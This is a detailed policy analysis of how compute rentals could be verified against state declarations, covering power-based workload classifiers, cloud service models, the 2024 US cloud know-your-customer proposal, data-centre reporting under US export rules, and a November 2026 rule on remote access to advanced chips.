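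Even at the better error rates, many of the classifier's flags could be wrong, because most rentals may not be training. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large rentals, of which 50 are training runs. The classifier would flag 49 of the 50, but also 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Measuring repeatedly over a 90-day rental would remove random errors, but it would not help with a scientific simulation that resembles training every time.

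Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the chip, with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise.

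The probe avoids relying on a chip's built-in sensors, because whoever operates the chip also controls the software that reads them and could report invented values or replay old ones. This is less of a concern for a provider checking a customer, because the customer of a managed cloud, as Rahman and Tajdari note, does not control the underlying system. An international verifier checking the provider would need something like the probe, which is one version of the external sensors that Baker and colleagues propose.

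A third approach, suggested by Heim and colleagues, is for providers to ask large customers to declare their intended use and then check it. Kimpson tested one way of checking in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson recorded an H200's current during the declared work, which was inference and idling, and then flagged whatever differed from the recording. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It needs no examples of training, but the recording has to be complete and genuine. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

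Given these results, providers could probably classify most of their honest customers' work. But none of the three experiments used more than eight chips at once, and the rentals that matter to a verifier involve thousands.

### Managed cloud, bare metal and colocation

How much of this a provider can see depends on what it sells. In a managed cloud, the provider keeps control of the physical machines and divides them among customers using software called a hypervisor. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole machine and is responsible for all the software on it. In colocation, the customer rents space in the building and brings its own chips.

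| Service | Who owns the chips | Who controls the machine's basic software | What the provider or landlord can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed cloud | Provider | Provider | Customer, chip type, chip-hours, site, network traffic, power, how busy the chips are |
| Bare metal | Provider | Customer | The same, except that it is difficult to see how busy the chips are |
| Colocation | Customer | Customer | Tenant, floor space, total electricity use |

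On bare metal, as on managed cloud, the provider owns the chips, bills for the hours and controls the network between the machines, so the chip-hours and the ceiling on operations are unchanged. The provider loses the easy readings from inside the chips, which makes it harder to replace the assumed 40% with a measurement or to classify the work. Power and network measurements from outside the machine can partly make up for this loss.

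A colocation landlord knows much less, because it has no reason to count the chips. It could try to infer their number from the electricity bill. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 H100s need around 13 megawatts. But on Epoch AI's figures for the DayOne campus in Johor, 13 megawatts would support about 16,000 H100-equivalents. A landlord who saw only the meter could not tell whether it was hosting 10,000 H100s or the equivalent of 16,000.

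The meter might still reveal what kind of work the tenant is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks the once-a-second rise and fall in a training run's power draw, even as its pace drifts. With five minutes of data at two or more readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of the runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the data were simulated, with one job accounting for 90% of the computing load's peak power. In a building with many tenants, the landlord would probably need a separate meter for each. The method also detects any other load with a similar cycle.

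In colocation, then, the tenant holds the useful records. If the tenant is a compute provider, like the US firm in the Malaysian example, it will have the invoices and customer files that the landlord lacks. If the tenant is an AI developer using its own chips, there is no invoice for chip-hours, and a verifier would have to start from the host state's inventory and the chips' export records.

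## What would the 2024 US proposal have made providers report?

Cloud companies keep these records to run their businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed on 29 January of that year, would have made some of them compulsory. Providers would have sent a small part of the required records to the Commerce Department and kept the rest. The rule never took effect, but its text shows what the US government thought it needed to know about foreign customers and how much of that it was willing to leave in the providers' files.

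### Two executive orders

The rule began as a response to foreign hacking. In Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021, Trump wrote that foreign hackers rent American servers, and that by the time investigators have gone through the legal process, the hackers have moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence. He gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to propose regulations requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would have to record the customer's name, national identification number, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, along with the IP address, date and time of each login. The order does not mention AI or how much capacity a customer rents.

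The 180 days ended in July 2021. Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21, but did not publish a proposal until January 2024. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. One section directed Commerce to make providers report whenever a foreign person does business with them to train a large AI model whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Commerce had to define which models counted. Until it did, the order covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a fast-networked cluster that was in a single data centre and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

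### Which providers and customers

The proposal applied to any "US person" that offers IaaS. This included American resellers and the overseas branches of American companies, but BIS said the term did not include a US provider's foreign subsidiaries. In the Malaysian example, the rule would probably not have covered the rental if the US provider had set up a Malaysian subsidiary that owned the chips and signed the contracts.

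The proposed rule would have covered bare-metal servers, free trials, content delivery networks and proxy services, with no minimum size. A student in Lyon renting one small virtual server would have gone through an identity check, just like a firm renting 4,000 H100s.

Each provider would have written a customer identification programme, a document that sets out how it establishes who its customers are. BIS left the methods largely to the provider, which could rely on documents or on other evidence so long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. For each foreign customer the provider had to obtain at least:

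- the name, including any trading names
- the principal place of business, the country of incorporation and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the names of the beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each login

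The provider would have had to keep all this information, along with a record of how it verified the customer's identity, for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. BIS dropped the national identification number that Order 13984 had asked for, because public feedback persuaded it that checking these numbers would be unduly burdensome.

Like Egan and Heim, the proposed rule defined beneficial owners as people, not companies. If the Chinese firm rented through its Singapore subsidiary, the file would have held the names of the Singaporean company and one or more people, but not necessarily the name of the parent company. The minimum list doesn't include the owners' nationality, although the provider would have had to establish whether they were US persons.

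The rule might not have covered a foreign company's US subsidiary at all. Any company organised under US law counts as a US person, as does any individual located in the country. The identity checks stop once the provider concludes that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. Suppose a Chinese company with widely scattered shareholders rents through a Delaware subsidiary whose managers live in California. No shareholder reaches 25%, and the provider could reasonably decide that only the managers have substantial control. BIS asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

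US providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran identification programmes of the same standard. A provider would have had to produce a reseller's written programme within ten days if Commerce asked, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem. Resellers would have kept the files on their own customers. If a Thai firm leased 4,000 chips from an American provider and sublet them to a Chinese developer, the provider's file would name the Thai firm, the Thai firm's file would name the developer, and Commerce would have neither file.

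### What would have gone to Commerce

Each provider would have certified to Commerce once a year that its identification programme met the standard. It would have described its tools for verifying customers and for detecting cyberattacks and large training runs, along with its services and customer bases in foreign countries. It would also have given its total number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose holders it had been unable to verify, with a plan for dealing with each. Commerce might have learned that a provider had a lot of business in Malaysia, but not who the customers were or how many chips they had.

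The report on AI training would have given Commerce much more information about far fewer customers. The proposal would have required a provider to file it within 15 days of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model that met its definition, or within 15 days of learning of one. It defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by not asking. The duty also covered a training run that started below the threshold and later passed it, and an investment in a foreign AI company paid partly in cloud credits. If a US company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in somebody else's building, the US company had to report. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its US provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

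This report would have contained the customer's identity, owners, payment details and logins, along with the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates and, apparently, the type of accelerator (that line is garbled). Finally, it would have said how the customer protects the model's weights and whether the customer had any serious security incidents in the previous four years.

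BIS never set the technical conditions that would have triggered the report. If it had kept the stopgap test from Order 14110, very few rentals would have qualified. The training run in the Malaysian example, at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, is a quarter of the minimum. Its 4,000 H100s peak at about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> 8-bit operations a second, less than a tenth of the speed the test required of a cluster. A customer would need around 50,000 H100s in one data centre to reach that speed with 8-bit numbers, or 100,000 with 16-bit numbers. Of the four Chinese rentals tabulated earlier, only ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are on that scale. Only training counted, so a foreign customer could have run a chatbot on any number of chips without triggering a report.

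| Information | Kept in the provider's or reseller's files | Sent to Commerce without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customer's name, address, payment and contact details | Yes | Only for large AI training |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | Only for large AI training |
| Login addresses and times | Yes | Only for large AI training |
| Foreign resellers | Yes | Yearly |
| Number of customers, and of unverified foreign accounts | Yes | Yearly |
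| Estimated operations and dates of a large training run | Yes | Within 15 days |
| Number of chips or chip-hours rented | Not required | No |
| Site of the data centre | Not required | No |

Under the proposed text, providers would keep customer files to make it easier to answer requests from law enforcement. That works for an investigator who has a suspicious IP address and wants to know whose account it belongs to. But somebody checking a state declaration starts with a national total and wants to know which customers make it up, so they have no name or address to ask about. The government, then, could see almost nothing about most rentals without asking.

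### Restrictions, exemptions and costs

The proposal would also have let Commerce prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them. Commerce could have applied these "special measures" to particular foreign persons, or to everyone in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people used or resold US cloud services for cyberattacks. A measure would have lasted up to 365 days unless Commerce extended it, and providers would have had at least 180 days to comply. Commerce could have acted only on grounds of malicious cyber activity, so it could not have cut off a customer merely because its home state had left a training run out of a declaration.

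A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification programme if it had a good enough system for detecting and stopping abuse of its services. This makes sense as cybersecurity policy, but it would have caused a problem for a verifier, because the largest cloud companies probably have the best abuse teams and so the best chance of an exemption, and theirs are the customer files a verifier would most want standardised. The duty to report AI training allowed no exemptions.

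The maximum civil fine for a false statement or missing report was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For the $43 million rental of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, the maximum would be $86 million. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

BIS estimated the total cost of compliance at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many firms resell cloud services. The low estimate assumes 25 providers. The high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the US census data, although BIS thought most of them would not be affected. It expected each identity check to take 20 minutes on average, and each report on AI training to take about as long.

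BIS put the government's own costs at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to $1.02 million, but either sum would be tiny compared with the cost of inspecting data centres.

### Objections and replies

Many of the arguments had already appeared in the 21 comments of 2021, which BIS discussed when it published the proposal. Some commenters thought identity checks would fail because skilled hackers can get around them. BIS reported this objection without really answering it. The objection is weaker for large AI rentals, where false details are harder to pass off.

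Most commenters worried about cost, and several asked to be allowed to fit the checks to the risk. BIS agreed and proposed letting each provider design its own programme. Others warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. BIS replied that it had tried to keep costs down for US businesses. Order 13984 already required Commerce to consider, before choosing a measure, whether that measure would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage, and the proposal repeated that requirement.

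Privacy was the hardest of these issues to settle inside the United States, because the European Union's data protection law also covers many of the customers. BIS maintained that the law either did not protect the information or had exceptions that allowed providers to collect it. A check on state declarations could avoid much of this dispute, because it requires the names of companies and the number of chips they rent, and has little use for an individual's home address or login history.

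A further round of comments closed on 29 April 2024. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade body for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of an IaaS product lacked a coherent and rational scope. It also said the proposal gave too little guidance on what a compliant programme would contain, though BIS had kept the guidance loose because commenters had asked for flexibility. It wanted Commerce to gather more evidence before adopting new requirements.

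The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the proposal's national security purpose. Much as BIS did, it described the programme as a way to help law enforcement and hinder foreign hackers.

The AI half of the proposal drew a different criticism. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, pointed out that without narrow technical limits, the definition of a covered model could include any sufficiently large model. That is a fault in a cybersecurity rule, because most large models have nothing to do with hacking. A verifier would prefer the broad definition, and would ideally remove the reference to hacking and define covered models by size alone.

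BIS would normally have replied to the 2024 comments when it issued a final rule.

### What became of the rule

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, which removed the basis for the report on AI training and for the new duties on foreign resellers. Order 13984, which Trump had signed, remained in force. Both orders rested on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. Trump continued that emergency in March 2026, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under it and notes that Order 14110 was revoked.

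Commerce could therefore still complete the customer identification half of the rule, but it shows little sign of intending to. AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists the three most important BIS actions planned for fiscal year 2026, which concern AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the department's wider agenda of trade rules in 2026 and did not mention the proposal as pending, postponed, completed or withdrawn. That is weaker evidence, since a cybersecurity rule might not count as a trade rule. Order 13984 set a deadline for proposing regulations but none for finishing them, so the rule could remain a proposal indefinitely.

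BIS has since turned to export licensing instead, most recently in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which does take into account where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

### The fields a cross-check needs

To compare a rental with what states declare, a verifier needs to know how much capacity the customer rented, for what period, in which data centre, and who the customer's ultimate parent is. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have reported the capacity and period only for large training runs, and in an inconvenient form.

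The report would have given the quantity of compute as an estimated number of operations. Suppose a provider had reported a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s over 90 days. That would take about 130,000 chips at 30% utilisation, 98,000 at 40%, or 78,000 at 50%. A host state's inventory counts chips, so the verifier could not have told whether the report agreed with it. The provider would have had the exact number of chips on its invoice.

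The reported dates would have been those of the expected training run, not of the rental. A customer who leased a cluster for two years and trained one qualifying model in the first three months would have appeared in the reports only for those three months. The dates would also have been forecasts. Providers would have had to correct a report that was inaccurate when they filed it, but it is not clear that they would have had to update an honest estimate that turned out wrong.

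The most surprising omission is the location of the chips. Providers would have had to report where the customer was based, where it would use the service from and where the training request came from. The chips' location hardly matters for finding a hacker, but a cross-check needs it, because without it nobody can tell whether a rental belongs with Malaysia's inventory or Indonesia's.

The form also had no field for the customer's ultimate parent, though providers would often have come across it while looking for the individual owners.

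## What must US-approved data centres abroad report?

The 2024 proposal relied on the US government's authority over American cloud companies. BIS also has influence over foreign data centres, because they may need US permission to receive restricted accelerators, and BIS can make regular reporting a condition of that permission. Eight months after the proposal, BIS published a rule that does this. The rule took effect, and it requires approved data centres to send BIS a list of their customers, including those not under suspicion.

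### The Data Center Validated End User programme

A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance, so that exporters can ship it certain goods without applying for a licence each time. The programme originally served companies in China and India. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened it on 2 October 2024 to data centres in any country for which exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia qualified. Malaysia and Indonesia, which host three of the four Chinese rentals tabulated earlier, did not, because exporters generally needed no licence to ship chips there until BIS began requiring one in November 2026.

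Either the data centre or a company that wants to supply it can apply for US approval. The application describes the data centre's owners, its security, its links with armed forces and blacklisted organisations, and how much compute each intended use requires. A cloud provider must also explain how it manages its tenants' access. Unless a law forbids it, the application lists the data centre's current and potential customers. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then review the application and consider whether the host government has given assurances that the chips will be used safely and securely.

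Once approved, the data centre reports to BIS twice a year, by 15 July for the first half and by 15 January for the second. The report has to include, "as appropriate":

- an inventory of the chips and other eligible items it has received
- when they arrived, and who received them
- how it is using its compute
- its current customers, with a description of each one's use

A company that re-exports chips to the data centre from a third country files its own half-yearly report, giving the quantity and value of its shipments. BIS can therefore compare the shipper's count with the data centre's, which is mirror reporting within one agency. The data centre must also let US officials inspect its records on site, including the inventory and the customer list. It may use the chips only at its own approved facilities, so the chips in the inventory stay at known addresses.

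Suppose the invented data centre with 10,000 H100s were in Abu Dhabi, BIS had approved it, and a French firm rented 4,000 of the chips from February to May. The July report would show the 10,000 chips, but whether it named the French firm would depend on what "current customers" means. An operator that listed only its customers on 30 June would leave the firm out of the July report, and out of the January report too, because the rental ended in May.

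Even for a customer on the list, the rule does not specify how to describe its use. "4,000 H100s from February to May" would be ideal for checking state declarations, but "language model training" would be nearly useless. The rule also does not require the name of the customer's ultimate parent or the names of a reseller's customers. BIS could easily close these gaps, because it sets the contents of the reports in each authorisation. It could ask for chip-hours and parent companies, and may already do so in some cases, though outsiders can't tell.

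The rule's one provision against outdated information treats everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact and requires the company to promptly report any material change. A new customer renting 40% of the chips would arguably be a material change.

BIS expected about ten applications to the programme, but no data centre appears to have joined. BIS said at launch that the export regulations would identify each approved data centre by name and location. The list published with the 2024 rule contains only companies in China and India from the older programme, and no data centre appears to have been added since. The application requirements were still in the regulations in June 2026, according to the copy kept by CustomsMobile, a customs information website.

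### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have added

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to ship advanced chips to any country. BIS would have judged applications by destination, the amount of computing power and the recipient's security.

The rule divided approved data centre operators into two groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies could have become universal VEUs, with one approval covering data centres across most of the world. Companies based in almost any other country not under an arms embargo could have become national VEUs, with approval for one country at a time. *New BIS License Types*, a notice to exporters, explains that a national VEU had to own its computing capacity and pass a review by several agencies.

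Because several firms may run a data centre together, BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made the owner of the chips responsible for applying. An owner that could not certify all the required information would have had to tell BIS who the other parties were, and might have needed written assurances from them. If one firm had owned a cluster and leased all of it to an IaaS provider, BIS would have learned the provider's name, but not necessarily the names of its customers.

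The rule would also have provided a public total for each country. Most countries would have been allocated 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would have exceeded this on their own. BIS set up a dashboard to show each country's allocation and how much of it had already been licensed to exporters. A verifier could have compared that running total with the host state's inventory.

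The total would have left out many of the largest data centres. In BIS's example, a company starts without VEU status, so its chips count against the host country's allocation. If it becomes a national VEU, it gets its own allocation, and its later purchases no longer count towards the country's. Chips for universal VEUs would not have counted either. The host state's inventory would include all of these chips, so an honest declaration could have been far higher than the dashboard's total.

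None of this was ever put into practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before that deadline BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The announcement did not repeal the rule. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the announcement was not a final agency action, and the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half.

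The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and confirmed that it had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this removed most of the rule, but that BIS kept some parts, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips. The Data Center VEU programme is older than the Diffusion Rule, so its reporting duties have presumably survived.

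### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The most prominent exports to which the US government has attached reporting conditions are those to the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments said that strong know-your-customer rules would govern access to its compute, which would be reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That month Microsoft disclosed the amounts it had permission to ship to the UAE, expressed in A100s, an older Nvidia chip a bit under a third as fast as the H100.

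| Operator | Host state | Chips approved by November 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
| Microsoft | UAE | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s, of which 60,400 approved in September 2025 | 26,000 |

These approvals total about 200,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than the four Chinese rentals tabulated earlier. The government does not routinely publish the licences it grants, so later ones may have raised the total. The approvals also only limit how many chips the operators may buy, so they do not show how many are running.

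Commerce said that G42 and Humain would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them. The companies might have to provide a customer list like the one in the VEU programme, or only show that the chips are still in the building. The VEU rule is probably the best public guide to what BIS would want, but that is a guess about how the agency tends to act, and the two companies' terms may differ from each other and from Microsoft's.

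The host governments may not need copies of the reports. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, so both governments could probably find out who the customers are by asking. That would give them a good basis for accurate declarations, but these ties also make the companies' reports to Washington a less independent check on those declarations. A report from Microsoft would be more independent of the UAE, though not of the United States. If the planned quota for the UAE goes ahead, with 80% of the chips going to US companies, most of the reports on new chips there would come from companies like Microsoft.

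### Remote users of H200s in China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on exports of advanced AI chips to China itself. It had presumed that it would refuse licences, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Nvidia H200 qualifies, as its TPP is about the same as an H100's.

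Under the policy, the applicant, normally the exporter, must give BIS a list of the intended remote (IaaS) users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of them. The exporter must get the names from the data centre operator or someone else who knows them. It must also submit the operator's know-your-customer procedures for keeping out military users and blacklisted companies.

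Identifying the ultimate parent is an improvement on the 2024 cloud proposal, which covered only individual owners. But the list is a limited record of rentals, because it contains only the users intended at the time of the application, with no number of chips and no dates. The rule does not require periodic updates, although an individual licence might. An operator has some reason to keep the list complete, because it must promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

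BIS seems to have expected little extra work for applicants. It predicted 100 more applications a year and estimated 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications using whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but unlike the VEU programme, the rule gives it no explicit right to visit the data centre. An independent American laboratory tests samples of each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter has stated. These tests help in converting numbers of chips into TPP, but they do not show who rents the chips.

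The list also covers a different kind of rental from the Malaysian example. Most of its users would presumably be Chinese firms renting chips inside China, which is both the host state and the customer state. The list would include a Russian firm using the same data centre but not a Brazilian one. It could therefore help somebody work out how China's domestic compute is divided among Chinese companies, but it would not fully account for foreign use there.

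The export figures may be more useful to a verifier than the names. An applicant has to show that the total TPP of its chip exported to China and Macau is at most half the total shipped to customers in the United States. BIS therefore receives a running total of lawful exports for each model of chip, which it could compare with a Chinese inventory if China declared one. The total would not include smuggled chips or chips designed by Chinese companies.

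### Who sees the reports

| Arrangement | Information | From whom, to whom | Does the host state see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU programme (2024) | Chip inventory, customers and their use, every six months | Data centre to BIS | No right to a copy |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | Identities of other firms running the site; TPP licensed per country | Owner of the chips to BIS; country totals from BIS to the public | Country totals only, unless it asked the operator |
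| Gulf approvals (2025) | Security and reporting conditions, details unpublished | Operators to the US government | Unknown, but it has close ties to G42 and Humain |
| H200 policy (2026) | Intended remote users from eight places, once | Data centre to exporter, exporter to BIS | No right to a copy |

The VEU programme comes closest to a customer ledger. BIS would have the number of chips at each approved site and the names of the customers, which is probably more than most host states know. It would still need each customer's ultimate parent, which is requested under the H200 policy, and the chip-hours and dates of each rental, which none of the published rules clearly requires. The larger limitation is that the programme is voluntary, so a data centre that gets its chips through ordinary licences, or in a country where it needs no licence, files no VEU reports.

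Nearly all of this information is secret. The public list of VEUs gives the company, the eligible goods and the site, but not the conditions, which BIS sets out in a letter to the company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally prevents the government from releasing licence applications and related information unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can obtain this information, but host states and international inspectors have no right to it. The Gulf totals are public because Commerce and Microsoft chose to announce them.

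Companies have good reasons to want this secrecy, since a list of customers and their compute use would be valuable to competitors. But if BIS compared the reports with a foreign government's declaration and announced a discrepancy, no one else could check its work. Sharing the reports with an international body would require a national-interest decision or a change in the law, and probably new contracts with the customers.

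## What does the US rule of November 2026 on remote access require?

Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could generally import Nvidia chips without a US licence, so BIS had no approval to which it could attach a reporting condition. A rule that took effect on 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, changed that. It contains two new licence requirements. One applies to chips anywhere outside the United States that will give large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. The other applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies that depends on reporting. (A third part of the rule concerns factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and has little to do with rentals.)

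This is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects comments, due by 19 January 2027. BIS writes "super intelligence" (SI) where its older documents use "artificial intelligence", because Executive Order 14434 replaced the term.

### Chips that serve Chinese customers

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) and confirmed that the requirement covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is in China. So a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance could not lawfully buy B200s for a building in Johor without a licence, but ByteDance could rent B200s that a Malaysian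 firm had bought. BIS calls the new control on remote access "a logical extension" of the old one on sales.

Section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips with "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. As in the 2024 cloud proposal, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries under such an embargo, including Iran and North Korea, but the large rentals reported so far are by Chinese companies.

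Two parts of the rule's wording would have been useful in that proposal. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the Chinese firm in the Malaysian example would gain nothing by renting through its Singapore subsidiary. The rule also covers indirect access. If a Thai firm leases chips from an American provider and sublets them to a Chinese developer, the American provider has to take the Chinese developer into account.

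US export rules often do not apply to a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that § 744.24 has no such exception. An exporter in Taiwan that builds American chips into its own servers therefore also needs a licence if it knows the servers are going to a data centre of this kind.

BIS will consider applications case by case and could attach conditions to any rental it approves. It may well refuse most applications, but the rule does not ban Chinese rentals outright.

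A licence may also become necessary after the chips have been installed. Suppose the US provider in Malaysia set up its 10,000 H100s in 2025 for Australian and Japanese customers, and in 2027 wants to rent 4,000 of them to the Chinese firm. Although no chips would move, the export regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the data centre's owner or operator would need a licence. BIS can therefore control the rental without calling it an export, which would contradict its 2009 opinion. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies to whoever holds the chips, even if that company took no part in the original export, for example because it bought them second-hand.

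The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a user sees. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. This could be a large gap for a verifier, because recommendation is central to TikTok, whose owner, ByteDance, is the biggest known customer in Southeast Asia, and the same accelerators can train a language model. An operator relying on the exception would need some way to know what its tenant was doing. The experiments described earlier mostly tested whether training can be distinguished from other work, which would not separate training a recommender from training a language model.

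### Existing contracts

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese customers when the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. An application still pending on that date is not enough. Many Chinese contracts in Southeast Asia run for years, so this provision will probably determine what happens to most of today's rentals.

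An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This unusual penalty threatens the operator's supply of new chips, but the quoted wording does not make the old contract illegal. This may be because a rental that continues unchanged involves no new shipment or change of use, so there may be no transaction for BIS to license. Morrison Foerster thinks that the provision's scope and its relation to the recommender exception both need discussion.

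### A threshold of about 760 H100s

The licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A cluster of 760 H100s is equivalent to about 300 B200s, since each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s. The H100 cluster draws roughly a megawatt and, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost a customer about $13 million a year.

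This threshold is low by the standards of AI training. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in six months and would need about a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, Wasil and colleagues' figure for the 2024 frontier. All four Chinese rentals in the earlier table are above the threshold. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia come to about eight times the threshold, and ByteDance's in Malaysia to almost 120 times. Under the stopgap test for the 2024 cloud proposal, providers would have had to report only when a cluster reached around 50,000 H100s.

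However, the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with 800 H100s for a week is above it, while one with 700 H100s for three years is below it, although the second can do more than a hundred times as much computing. Leaving out time makes sense if the purpose is to control where chips go, but an agreement that limited training runs would also need a threshold in chip-hours.

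Section 744.24 adds up the compute in "linked data centers", so an operator can't get below the threshold just by dividing a cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites 50 kilometres apart that run one customer's jobs together would count as one, but sites that aren't linked in this way would apparently be counted separately, even if the same Chinese firm rented 700 H100s at each.

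Accounts of the rule differ on whether the 12 million threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster refers to compute for "companies" and suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which implies a combined threshold. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, refers to compute for "an entity", which suggests a threshold for each customer. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 500 H100s in one building, the operator is far above a combined threshold and needs a licence, but it needs none if the threshold applies to each customer. A verifier would prefer a combined threshold, because the operator would then have to add up the compute of all its Chinese customers, including the small ones.

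### Licences for five countries, and the US exclusion

The second requirement applies to exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to transfers within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated reason is that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

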